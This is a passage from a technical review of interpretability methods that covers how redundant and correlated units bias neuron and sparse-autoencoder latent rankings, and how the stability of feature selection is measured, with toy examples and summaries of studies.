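3. Add the unit that gives the best prediction, and repeat.

In the six-feature example, a copy of A comes first because it explains 0.36 of the variance on its own. The other copies then add nothing, so B comes next with a gain of 0.16, followed by C with 0.0625. The three remaining copies come last. If each copy carries independent noise of variance 0.1, a second copy adds 0.016 to the variance explained by the first, still much less than C adds.

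A unit of pure noise would also add nothing at that point. A unit with a low greedy rank may therefore be a duplicate of the strongest unit or irrelevant, and the ranking doesn't show which. Greedy selection does find suppressors if it picks their partners first. With the units s + n and n from the earlier example, it first picks s + n, which explains half the variance of s, and then adds n, which allows the two together to explain the other half.

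The procedure is expensive when every candidate set needs a new probe. Choosing 50 of 768 units takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes for one concept. (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, give 37,893, which is the number for 51 units.)

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid the retraining with a probe based on Gaussian distributions. For each value v of the concept, they estimate the mean vector μᵥ and covariance matrix Σᵥ of all the units once. The distribution for any subset S then follows immediately, because its mean and covariance are just the matching entries of μᵥ and Σᵥ. Bayes' rule turns these distributions into a prediction from the subset's activations h_S:

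p(v | h_S) = p(v) · N(h_S; μᵥ,S, Σᵥ,S) / sum over all values u of p(u) · N(h_S; μᵤ,S, Σᵤ,S),

where N is the Gaussian density and p(v) is how often the value occurs. At each step, they add the unit that gives the highest total log-probability to the correct labels in a validation set. They also use a prior that strengthens the diagonal of each covariance matrix. Without it, the matrix may have no inverse, for example when there are more units than examples. Exact copies cause the same failure, and the prior would prevent it there too.

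Torroba Hennigen and colleagues selected units by predictive performance partly because they suspected that selecting by weight would be sensitive to collinear features. They tested grammatical properties such as tense and number in 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 units in the last layer of multilingual BERT were enough to capture most of the available information. For fastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector, about 10 were enough.

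They conclude that a few neurons encode most of these properties. The results support only the narrower claim that a few neurons are enough to predict the properties, because greedy selection, like recursive elimination, leaves out duplicate neurons.

The Gaussian assumption can also cause the probe to model a new unit badly, which can make its predictions worse even though adding units never reduces the information available about a label. Stańczak and colleagues measured the share of the uncertainty about a label that a probe removes, using random sets of units from multilingual BERT. The Gaussian probe's share averaged −0.15 with 10 units and −1.20 with 50. A negative share means that its probabilities were worse than using the frequency of each label. Its accuracy was often still good, so the main fault was overconfidence.

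They propose training one linear probe while randomly switching units off, so that the same weights work reasonably well for any subset. On greedily chosen sets, this probe performed about as well as the Gaussian probe when the sets were small and far better when they were large. But because its weights are shared across subsets, it performs worse than probes retrained on each set. For random sets of 50 units, it removed 0.21 of the uncertainty on six test properties, compared with 0.36 for the retrained probes.

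Shared weights can also bring back the problem with copies. In a simplified version of this training on the six-feature example, with squared error and each unit switched off half the time, each copy of A gets a weight of 0.24, too small for one copy to predict well alone. Adding a second copy then appears to raise the explained variance by 0.115, more than the 0.0625 from adding C, although the second copy brings no new information. The resulting order is A, B, A, C, A, A, the same as in recursive elimination.

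### Choosing a rule

The table compares the rules on the six-feature example, using greedy selection with a newly fitted probe for each set.

| Rule | Order | Variance explained by top two | Variance explained by top three | Columns needed to include every copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from one fit | B, C, A, A, A, A | 0.2225 | 0.5825 | 6 |
| Separate scores | A, A, A, A, B, C | 0.36 | 0.36 | 4 |
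| Greedy selection | A, B, C, A, A, A | 0.52 | 0.5825 | 6 |
| Recursive elimination | A, B, A, C, A, A | 0.52 | 0.52 | 6 |

The weights do well with three columns only because the example has just two signals besides A. If it had five more independent signals as strong as C, all five would rank above A.

Greedy selection therefore suits a researcher who wants a small predictive set. For a complete list, it is better to score the units separately and keep every unit whose score is too high to be chance. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 units, requiring a correlation with the label of at least about 0.14 limits the risk of including any unrelated unit to 5 percent. This threshold would keep all four copies of A, as well as B and C. As with any marginal score, the list will miss suppressors.

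The rules also differ in speed. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the difference in means when an experiment has to be very fast, their version of recursive elimination for testing many set sizes, and an exact search when a researcher needs a guarantee. But they save time by shortlisting neurons by mean difference before running either slower method. In the six-feature example, a shortlist of four would contain only copies of A, and no later step could recover B or C. A longer shortlist makes this less likely.

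Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared the difference in means with lasso weights for selecting neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Selecting by lasso weights gave better sets when few neurons were kept, but the difference in means generally overtook it somewhere between 5 and 10 neurons. One would expect the difference in means to do worse on small sets if its top-ranked neurons were redundant. The evidence for this is only indirect, though, because the experiment varied the correlation between concepts, such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter, not the number of duplicate neurons.

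### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers often judge a ranking by training a probe on its top units, using the same kind of probe that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov point out that the resulting accuracy depends on the quality of both the probe and the ranking. It can be high despite badly chosen units if the probe is good, or low despite well-chosen units if the probe is poor.

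They therefore tested every ranking with both a linear probe and a Gaussian probe. The rankings came from the weights of a linear probe, greedy selection with the Gaussian probe, and Probeless. They also tested the reverse of each ranking and a random order. Their data covered 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. They took activations from layers 2, 7 and 12 of two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for each model.

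In almost half of the combinations, all the rankings beat the random order, which beat all the reversed ones. The rest fell into two patterns that show how much the probe matters:

- In one, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own ranking.
- In the other, the Gaussian probe failed to model the activations, and the linear probe beat it even when the linear probe used a random or reversed ranking.

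The Gaussian probe's high accuracy came partly from memorising words. To test for this, Antverg and Belinkov trained the probes to predict a random label assigned to each word. These labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. They subtracted accuracy on this task from accuracy on the real one, and the linear probe had the larger difference in every combination once the sets were big enough. Memorisation helps most with parts of speech, where classes such as pronouns contain a small, fixed group of words.

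To compare the rankings fairly, they used the same probe with each one. Even the linear probe was more accurate with the greedy ranking than with its own when few units were used, though its own ranking was better for larger sets. The Probeless ranking gave decent accuracy, but usually less than the other two.

Redundancy could explain why the greedy ranking performs best for small sets. It skips units that repeat information, while Probeless can fill several places with units that carry the same signal, and weight ranking can place a strong signal low on the list. This is an inference, because Antverg and Belinkov did not measure how strongly the selected units correlated with each other.

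Redundancy does less to explain why weight ranking does better for large sets. In the six-feature example, the two rankings explain the same amount once they include three or more columns. Antverg and Belinkov point to early greedy choices, which can exclude the best large sets, and to the Gaussian probe, which undervalues units whose activations are not Gaussian. The second explanation fits the probe's failures elsewhere in their data.

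Every combination of the three lists of the top 100 units shared more units than expected by chance, and the weight and Probeless lists usually overlapped most. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* later compared more methods and reported that the best ones share over 60 percent of their top neurons.

Probeless was also the most consistent across languages. Its lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of 100 units in layer 7 of M-BERT, compared with 13 by chance, while the greedy lists rarely overlapped much. Redundancy would again produce this pattern, because separate scores rank near-copies close together in both languages, while greedy selection may take one copy in Spanish and another in French.

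### Whether the model uses the units

Antverg and Belinkov also changed the activations of the top-ranked units and checked which word the model then predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French. Setting units to zero had little effect unless they removed hundreds, so they shifted the units towards a different value of the attribute instead. To change a word from value z to value z′, they replaced the activation h of each selected unit with

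h + α · (q(z′) − q(z)),

where α falls from 8 for the highest-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest. They counted a success when the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps".

The table averages their results over eight language-attribute pairs, with three layers for each pair. Each cell gives the success rate once changing more units stopped helping much, and the number of units changed by that point.

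| Models | Weight ranking | Greedy Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-BERT | 21%, 93 units | 16%, 91 units | 25%, 59 units |
| XLM-R | 20%, 79 units | 9%, 90 units | 20%, 51 units |
| Models of a single language | 36%, 51 units | 32%, 53 units | 36%, 33 units |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses more than the other two rankings do. In M-BERT, it had a higher success rate than weight ranking in 19 of 24 cases, but they acknowledge that the two were about equal in XLM-R. They describe Probeless as superior in most of the experiments on single-language models, though a poor result on French tense lowers its average success rate to that of weight ranking. Its advantage in the number of units was more consistent, as it needed about a third fewer in all three groups of models. However, it caused more unrelated errors in M-BERT,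 so some of its units affect other properties of the word.

However, the test favours Probeless, because the intervention shifts each unit by the difference in means, which is also what Probeless ranks units by. For an attribute with two values, no other choice of k units would change the activations as much. Probeless might therefore need fewer units only because the intervention moves its units further. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total change in activation.

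Redundancy may also contribute, especially to the poor results of the greedy ranking. Suppose the next layer of the network adds up all four copies of A. Shifting the top three greedy units, A, B and C, changes only one of the copies, while shifting the top four Probeless units changes all four. If redundancy is the reason, adding each greedy unit's close correlates to the selection should improve the greedy ranking's success rate. Antverg and Belinkov did not run this test, and the probe handles non-Gaussian units poorly, which could also explain the gap.

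### Separate scores for personality concepts

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) look for units that encode personality traits. They gave language models the 60 statements of the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard questionnaire with 12 statements for each of five traits, and asked which trait each statement described. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For every unit in its feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately), they used average precision to measure how well the unit's activation separated one trait's statements from the other 48.

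The top 1,000 units for each trait were concentrated around layers 6–11 and 16–19. Harada and Hamada raised the activations of the top 30 percent of units for a target trait and lowered those for the statement's true trait. In layer 16, this changed a probe's answer to the target trait in over 80 percent of cases for some traits, but changing only that layer's units had almost no effect on the model's own answer. Changing the top 30 percent across the whole model shifted its answer in up to about half of the cases, but also affected untargeted traits more.

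This design addresses part of the redundancy problem, because scoring units separately doesn't penalise duplicates, and changing so many at once makes it less likely that unselected copies will preserve the original signal. But Harada and Hamada do not examine redundancy among the units for one trait. Thirty percent of the model's feed-forward units (about 459,000) is nearly 138,000, and the results can't show whether these carry many distinct signals or repeat a few. A greedy search within the selected units would help answer that.

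They found that overlap between traits was far below chance, and they take this as a sign that the traits have largely separate units. But the scoring itself lowers the overlap, because a unit that ranks one trait's statements highest must rank the others' lower.

Sixty statements are also very few for scoring so many units. By chance alone, about 67 units would respond more strongly to the five statements about a given trait than to any of the other 55. Some of the top 1,000 may therefore be false positives, and repeating the scoring on new statements about the same traits would help identify them.

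## Correlated features in sparse autoencoders

Grouping and separate scoring both use the network's existing units. A researcher can instead train a sparse autoencoder on the activations and rank its latents rather than the neurons. This can remove redundancy, because one latent can represent a concept that many neurons share. But when concepts are correlated during the autoencoder's training, a latent may mix two concepts or miss some cases of one, and a second training run may produce different latents.

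### Why one latent per concept seems plausible

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector a into a longer list of latents f, and the decoder turns the latents into a reconstruction â:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec.

In the simplest version, σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a latent's *decoder direction*, the pattern it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

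‖a − â‖² + λ · S(f),

where S penalises activity. One common choice for S is the sum of the latents' activations (an L1 penalty, which the lasso also applies to weights). *TopK* autoencoders have no penalty, but keep only the k most active latents on each input and set the others to zero.

If each activation vector is the sum of a few concept directions from a large collection, the sparsest accurate reconstruction should use one latent per concept. In the six-feature example, a single latent could ideally replace the four copies of A, with a decoder direction that has nonzero entries in all four columns. A probe would then give that latent A's full weight. Because a latent combines all the neurons, it could also capture a concept spread across hundreds of weakly correlated neurons, which clustering by correlation would miss.

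### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A dictionary (the full set of latents) may have fewer latents than the network has concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a latent in such a dictionary tends to absorb part of any correlated concept that has no latent of its own. They call this *hedging*.

They start with two concepts, each of which adds a direction of length 1 to a 50-dimensional activation vector, at right angles to the other. The autoencoder has only one latent. When the concepts occur independently, the latent matches the first concept exactly. When they are related, the result depends on how:

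- If the second concept occurs only alongside the first, in 20 percent of its appearances, the latent includes the second at about a quarter of the first's strength. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixture makes the latent fire no more often.
- If the second concept occurs in 20 percent of inputs with the first and 10 percent of those without it, the latent mixes the two under a weak penalty but not under a strong one.
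- If those two rates are swapped, the latent includes a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

The loss curve explains why. Suppose that the first concept appears alone in 30 percent of inputs and with the second in 10 percent, and that the encoder and decoder use the same direction. If this direction makes an angle θ with the first concept, the expected reconstruction error is

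0.3 · sin²θ + 0.1 · (1 − sin 2θ).

The first term is the error on inputs with only the first concept, and the second is the error on inputs with both. A latent for the first concept alone has θ = 0 and an error of 0.1. Tilting it slightly barely increases the error on the first group of inputs and immediately reduces it on the second. The minimum error, 0.070, is at about 17 degrees, where the second concept has 30 percent of the first's strength. Swapping the two percentages moves the minimum to about 40 degrees, nearly an equal mixture. Chanin and colleagues found that adding a sparsity penalty did not move either minimum.

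Hedging therefore creates merged units. At 17 degrees, the latent has a correlation of 0.99 with the first concept and 0.55 with the second. A latent that represents only the first concept has a correlation of 0.41 with the second. A probe for either concept would give the merged latent a large weight, so a researcher could easily mistake it for a unit devoted to the second concept.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by training autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They added 64 latents to a copy of each trained autoencoder and continued training both versions on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latents' directions. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions.

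The Gemma dictionaries had 128 to 65,536 latents. The shift was far larger in those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it never reached zero. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets. I find the trend with width more convincing than the fact that the shift never reached zero, because trained latents probably lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. Ordinary differences between training runs could therefore also produce a larger shift along them than along random directions.

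### Absorption and splitting in wide dictionaries

Adding latents reduces hedging, but it can make *absorption* worse. In absorption, a specific latent takes over cases that a general latent should cover. In an example from Chanin and colleagues, a latent for US cities fails to fire on New York and Detroit, which have their own latents.

Sparsity can cause the latent for a general concept to stay inactive when a more specific concept is present. Suppose the two concepts have directions of length 1, at right angles, and the specific one never occurs without the general one. If each latent represents one concept, both must fire when both concepts are present, with a total activation of 2. If the specific latent's decoder direction instead points along the sum of the two concept directions, that latent alone can reconstruct both concepts equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

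Absorption leaves gaps in a general latent, which fails to fire on some cases that more specific latents cover. Suppose that US cities appear in 25 percent of inputs. The general latent fires on 15 percent, and five latents for single cities cover another 2 percent each. A least-squares probe for US cities needs all six. After standardising, the general latent gets a weight of 0.82 and each of the others 0.32. A latent for a city that appears in only 0.1 percent of inputs would get 0.07. Ranking by weight therefore puts the single-city latents below the general one, in order of frequency, and a researcher who kept only the top latent would miss 40 percent of the cases. Clustering by correlation wouldn't group the six together, because the general latent's correlation with each of the others is only −0.06.

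In *splitting*, several narrow latents entirely replace a general one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that this can happen when moving from a smaller dictionary to a larger one. Each narrow latent covers only part of the concept, so the narrow latents aren't redundant unless those parts overlap.

Suppose a concept appears in half the inputs, and ten latents each cover a different tenth of its cases. Each latent has a correlation of 0.23 with the concept and a standardized least-squares weight of 0.44, compared with 1 for a single latent that covers the whole concept. Ranking latents by weight can therefore understate the importance of a concept that the autoencoder has split, as it does when latents are copies of each other. But removing one of the ten latents and refitting loses 18 percent of the concept's variance,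 although that latent explains only 5 percent by itself. With copies, removing one loses less variance than it explains by itself, so comparing the two scores can distinguish splitting from duplication.

Chanin and colleagues propose a remedy based on *matryoshka* autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries together and require each smaller one to reconstruct the activations by itself. This discourages the gaps that absorption leaves in general latents, but hedging occurs in the smallest dictionaries because they are narrow. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues weight each nested dictionary's loss so that the two effects roughly cancel.

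In a toy model with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, giving the inner dictionary a weight of 0.25 recovered the concepts almost perfectly. When the specific concepts had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three. The Gemma-2-2B experiments used five nested dictionaries, each with 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This weighting beat both ordinary sparse autoencoders and standard matryoshka ones on sparse probing and on a measure of splitting. It also did better on one test of whether latents keep concepts separate, but a similar test favoured a ratio above 0.75, and the disagreement remained unexplained.

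### A failed prediction about absorption

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tried to predict when absorption should occur. They use the word for a different outcome, in which one direction for a general concept such as fruit replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. In their model, k members of a family are active at once, and each contributes a shared parent direction of length 1 plus its own direction of squared length α². Each active latent costs λ. Using a latent for every member costs λk and leaves no error, while using only a parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent latent is therefore cheaper when

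λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

With α² = 0.25 and three active members, the threshold is 0.375. The formula agreed with a simulation to within 15 percent in all 30 settings, but the simulation compared the same two losses used to derive the formula. Trained TopK autoencoders came close to the predicted crossover in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhang and colleagues then preregistered a test on a real language model. They used 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and a public autoencoder with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M. They found the most active latent for each word, then calculated how many words in each family shared the most common one. They predicted that families with a higher threshold would share less, with a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower counting as a success and anything above −0.3 as a failure. The correlation was +0.41, so the prediction failed.

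They had also committed to repeating the test at a different point in the network and on the larger Pythia-410M. The correlations were +0.12 for the smaller model and +0.49 for the larger one, so the prediction failed in these tests too. They attribute this to family size, because words in a small family are more likely to share a top latent by chance. Controlling for size reduced the original correlation to +0.14, which removes most of the unexpected result but doesn't produce the predicted one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may not transfer to real autoencoders.

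They then developed another measure, which compares how well the decoder directions match a family's parent direction with how well they match its members' directions. They fixed the measure's definition before testing it on new families. Its correlation with the predicted threshold, controlling for family size, was −0.61 across 75 families in layer 6 and −0.91 across 41 families in layer 11. Random groups of words did not reproduce these results.

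This is good evidence that the dictionary reflects families of related words, at least in those layers of Pythia-160M, but the original prediction about which latents fire remains unsupported. Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate the parent direction differently in the two layers, and they have not yet tried the new measure on the larger model. When they added directions to the network's activations, the parent and member directions had the same median effect on its output, so the intervention doesn't identify a parent latent either.

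They argue that hedging cannot explain their results because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents are closely aligned, with a median cosine of 0.94. But Chanin and colleagues showed that hedging changes both directions in the same way, so this alignment is not evidence against hedging.

### Probing latents and raw activations

If latents match concepts better than neurons do, probes trained on latents should need fewer examples and be less easily misled by irrelevant patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. They selected up to 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes, trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on them, and compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

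The researchers tested whether having latent probes as an extra option would help. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The extra option did not help when they cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression on raw activations, latent probes showed no advantage with mislabelled examples and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for instance in language.

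Some of the selected latents had little to do with the task. The top eight for a probe that detects the phrase "living room" included one that responded to scientific equipment. Keeping only the latent with the most relevant description raised the score on altered inputs by 0.024, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readable descriptions are an advantage of latents, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without an autoencoder could provide many of the same insights.

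The results apply to these latents when selected by this method. Difference in means ignores overlap between latents, so some of the 128 it selected may be redundant. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging and absorption also worsen the performance of latent probes, but they have not shown how much of the gap each causes.

The autoencoder can also discard information before it reaches the probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) notes that a TopK autoencoder with k = 64 sets almost all of its 512,000 latents to zero, so the study also trained probes on the values before this step. These probes performed as well as those trained on the values after it when the study took each latent's maximum over the text, so the zeroing doesn't always matter.

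Sparse autoencoders also lose information through reconstruction error, which the usual score, the share of variance explained, can understate. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance in the activations. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, and the autoencoder failed to explain 33 percent of the variance outside it.

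Newer autoencoders have made latents more competitive with raw activations. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, apply a learned linear transformation to the activations before looking for latents, and use the same directions to detect latents and to reconstruct the transformed activations. On the sparse probing tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders, their latents beat both raw activations and earlier autoencoders. The gains were marginal on Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark. Noroozi and colleagues limited the number of units a probe could use, a setting where latents should help most. Their results support using latents to get a short list of predictive units, but give less reason to expect better accuracy from a probe that can read the whole activation vector.

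### Agreement between dictionaries

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different latents if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two such dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions. They found that 30 percent of latents were shared on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, and 42 percent on Pythia-160M, with 32,768. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other dictionary.

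Agreement between runs was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Some latents with no match in another run were still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A researcher who ranks the latents of one dictionary may therefore miss a meaningful latent that another run would have found.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. The table compares four types of autoencoder at similar sparsity.

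| Type | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained for several values of k | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| A learned threshold for each latent | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. More training makes latents more reproducible, but only to a limited extent, and about 8 percent of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

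Although the unstable latents rarely matched one by one across runs, together they covered much the same part of activation space each time, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where 20 of 100 concept directions lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane but divided it among their latents differently in each run. Least squares can similarly divide weight among exact copies of a feature in different ways.

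Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents matter more. Removing a random set of stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Delisle and Tan seem to have found the opposite. They ranked latents by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. In five of their ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

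The two results are compatible because Delisle and Tan's finding mainly concerns the highest-ranked latents. Some models have *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates, which put most of the variance along one direction. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct that direction with many different sets of latents whose other components cancel. These latents make up about 1 percent of a dictionary, but setting one to zero breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage. Across whole dictionaries, important latents were slightly more reproducible than unimportant ones.

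This kind of redundancy makes latents look more important when ablated, whereas copies of a latent make each other look less important. Delisle and Tan tested several remedies. Adding an L1 penalty to GPT-2's TopK autoencoder raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and restoring it afterwards raised the share to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. Excluding latents aligned with that direction from the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining.

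In every model, removing the dominant direction changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across four text classification tasks. Probes can therefore be equally accurate on dictionaries whose top latents differ greatly in how consistently they recur across training runs, so high accuracy doesn't show that another run would produce the same latents. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest pooling several dictionaries, keeping the latents that recur most often and training briefly from there. In GPT-2, this gave a more stable dictionary that reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, but it required training several autoencoders first.

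## Checking whether a ranking repeats

A trustworthy ranking of units should stay much the same when the researcher collects new examples or changes the random seed. Redundancy makes this hard. When several units carry the same signal and a method needs only one of them, the choice depends on sampling noise and may change on the next run.

*Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) gives three reasons for unstable selection: too few observations, nearly identical features, and different sets of features that contain the same information. Too few observations can make the whole ranking unreliable, while nearly identical features only make the choice between them arbitrary. A researcher can often tell these cases apart by comparing repeated runs first by individual feature and then by group.

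### Refitting on resampled data

1. Draw many bootstrap samples from the labelled examples. Each has the size of the original dataset and is drawn with replacement.
2. On each sample, repeat everything that produced the ranking, including the choice of penalty and any elimination, with a new random seed.
3. Compare the weight vectors, for instance by their average pairwise correlation, and compare the sets of top k units.
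4. Add up the weights within each group of correlated units, after matching their signs, and compare the groups in the same way.

If the examples are words, the researcher should resample whole sentences, because words from the same sentence are not independent.

Suppose two lasso probes in the six-feature example put all of A's weight on different copies:

| | A, copy 1 | A, copy 2 | A, copy 3 | A, copy 4 | B | C |
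|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Second run | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The two probes make identical predictions, but their weight vectors have a correlation of −0.15. Adding up the weights within each group gives 0.55, 0.35 and 0.2 for both probes, so the group sums have a correlation of 1.

Bootstrap samples make a ranking look more repeatable than it is, because they all share the sampling error of one dataset. In the earlier pair of near-copies, the least-squares weights came out as 0.45 and 0.16, although both should be about 0.30. The gap is one standard error, so about 84 percent of bootstrap samples would rank the same copy first. Two bootstrap samples would therefore agree on the order 73 percent of the time, compared with half the time for two fresh datasets. With enough labelled data, it is better to split the examples into separate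 parts and fit one probe to each.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Large sets of units overlap even when someone picks them at random. Two random halves of a layer share half their units on average. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 measures of stability and found that none met all five of their requirements. A measure should work for sets of varying size, fall as the selection varies more, stay within fixed bounds, reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and have a constant expected value under random selection. They propose

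Φ = 1 − (average of s² over all units) / ((k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)),

where s² = p(1 − p) · M/(M − 1).

Here M is the number of runs, d the number of units, k̄ the average number of units selected per run, and p the share of runs that select a given unit. The denominator is the average variance that random selection would produce, so Φ is 1 when every run selects the same units and about 0 when the runs select at random. Nogueira and colleagues also derive confidence intervals, and they adopt a scale from research on agreement between raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent.

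In the two lasso runs, each probe selects three of the six columns. Both runs select B and C, but each selects a different copy of A. Each of those two copies has p = 0.5 and s² = 0.5, so the average of s² over the six columns is 1/6. The denominator is 1/4, so Φ = 1 − (1/6)/(1/4) = 1/3. On this scale the agreement is poor, even though the two selections contain the same information.

Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, showed that existing measures systematically underestimate stability when features are strongly correlated. Bommert and Rahnenführer's remedy is to count close substitutes as matches. For two selected sets V and W, their preferred index is

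(shared features + substitutes − E) / (√(|V| · |W|) − E),

where |V| and |W| are the sizes of the sets. To find the substitutes, they count the features found only in V that have a close match among those found only in W, do the same in the other direction, and take the smaller count. A close match means a similarity of at least 0.9 in their experiments. E is the average of shared features plus substitutes for random sets of the same sizes, which they estimate by simulation. With more than two runs, they average the index over all pairs.

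The two lasso runs share B and C, and their copies of A are substitutes, so the count is 3. The denominator uses √(3 · 3) = 3, so the index is 1. Most of the columns are copies, so the agreement expected by chance, E, is high, at 2.18 out of 3. If a third run selected B and two other copies of A, it would share B with the first run and have one substitute for the first run's copy of A, so the count would be 2. The index would be −0.22, slightly worse than chance, because the extra copy of A does not make up for the missing C.

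Bommert and Rahnenführer tried four ways of counting substitutes and recommend this one because it is the fastest. All four gave nearly the same results on both artificial and real data.

### Comparing stability for units and groups

When the units change from run to run but the groups stay the same, redundancy is the likely cause. The researcher can then report the groups with some confidence, but not the order of the units within them. More data will not settle that order if the units are interchangeable.

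When the groups change too, the signal may be weak or the examples too few. Several unrelated units may also predict the concept about equally well, so which of them reach the top k depends on chance. Repeating the check with more examples helps identify these cases, because the ranking should become more stable.

Instability at both levels can still come from redundancy. Ten units with pairwise correlations of only 0.25 may be largely interchangeable in a probe, but neither clustering nor a similarity threshold of 0.9 would group them as substitutes. Bommert and Rahnenführer acknowledge that no existing stability measure detects when different sets are equivalent only as wholes. If probes from different runs use different groups but make nearly the same predictions on new inputs, this kind of redundancy is a plausible explanation.

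Hamer and Dupont, in *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces*, found that in biomedical data the individual features selected varied between runs much more than the groups of similar features they came from. They ran several selection methods on 100 bootstrap samples of each of six datasets, selecting about 20 features each time. They compared Φ with their own measure, which matches features between two runs to maximise the importance that similar features share. On a dataset with 22,283 genes and 31 examples, Φ ranged from 0.06 to 0.24 across the methods, while their measure ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. The difference was smaller on another gene dataset, where Φ ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 and their measure from 0.36 to 0.47.

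Hamer and Dupont conclude that correlation between features causes much of the instability. They are probably right, but the gap exaggerates the effect because their measure does not subtract the agreement expected by chance. With 31 examples, even unrelated genes have an absolute correlation of about 0.15 on average, and the matching picks the most similar partners, which raises chance agreement further.

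### Planting copies of a known unit

A ranking can be stable and still be wrong. With a ridge penalty of 0.1 and 1,000 examples, almost every sample from the six-feature example would rank B first and C second. Φ for the top two would be close to 1, even though they leave out the strongest signal. Resampling cannot reveal correlation bias, because every sample contains the same copies.

A researcher can test for this bias by adding copies on purpose:

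1. Choose a unit that ranks near the top and has no close correlates.
2. Add a copy of its column to the probe's training data, with a little independent noise. The network itself stays unchanged.
3. Repeat the whole ranking procedure and record the unit's new rank among the original units.
4. Add more copies and repeat.
5. As a control, add the same number of copies with their values shuffled across examples.

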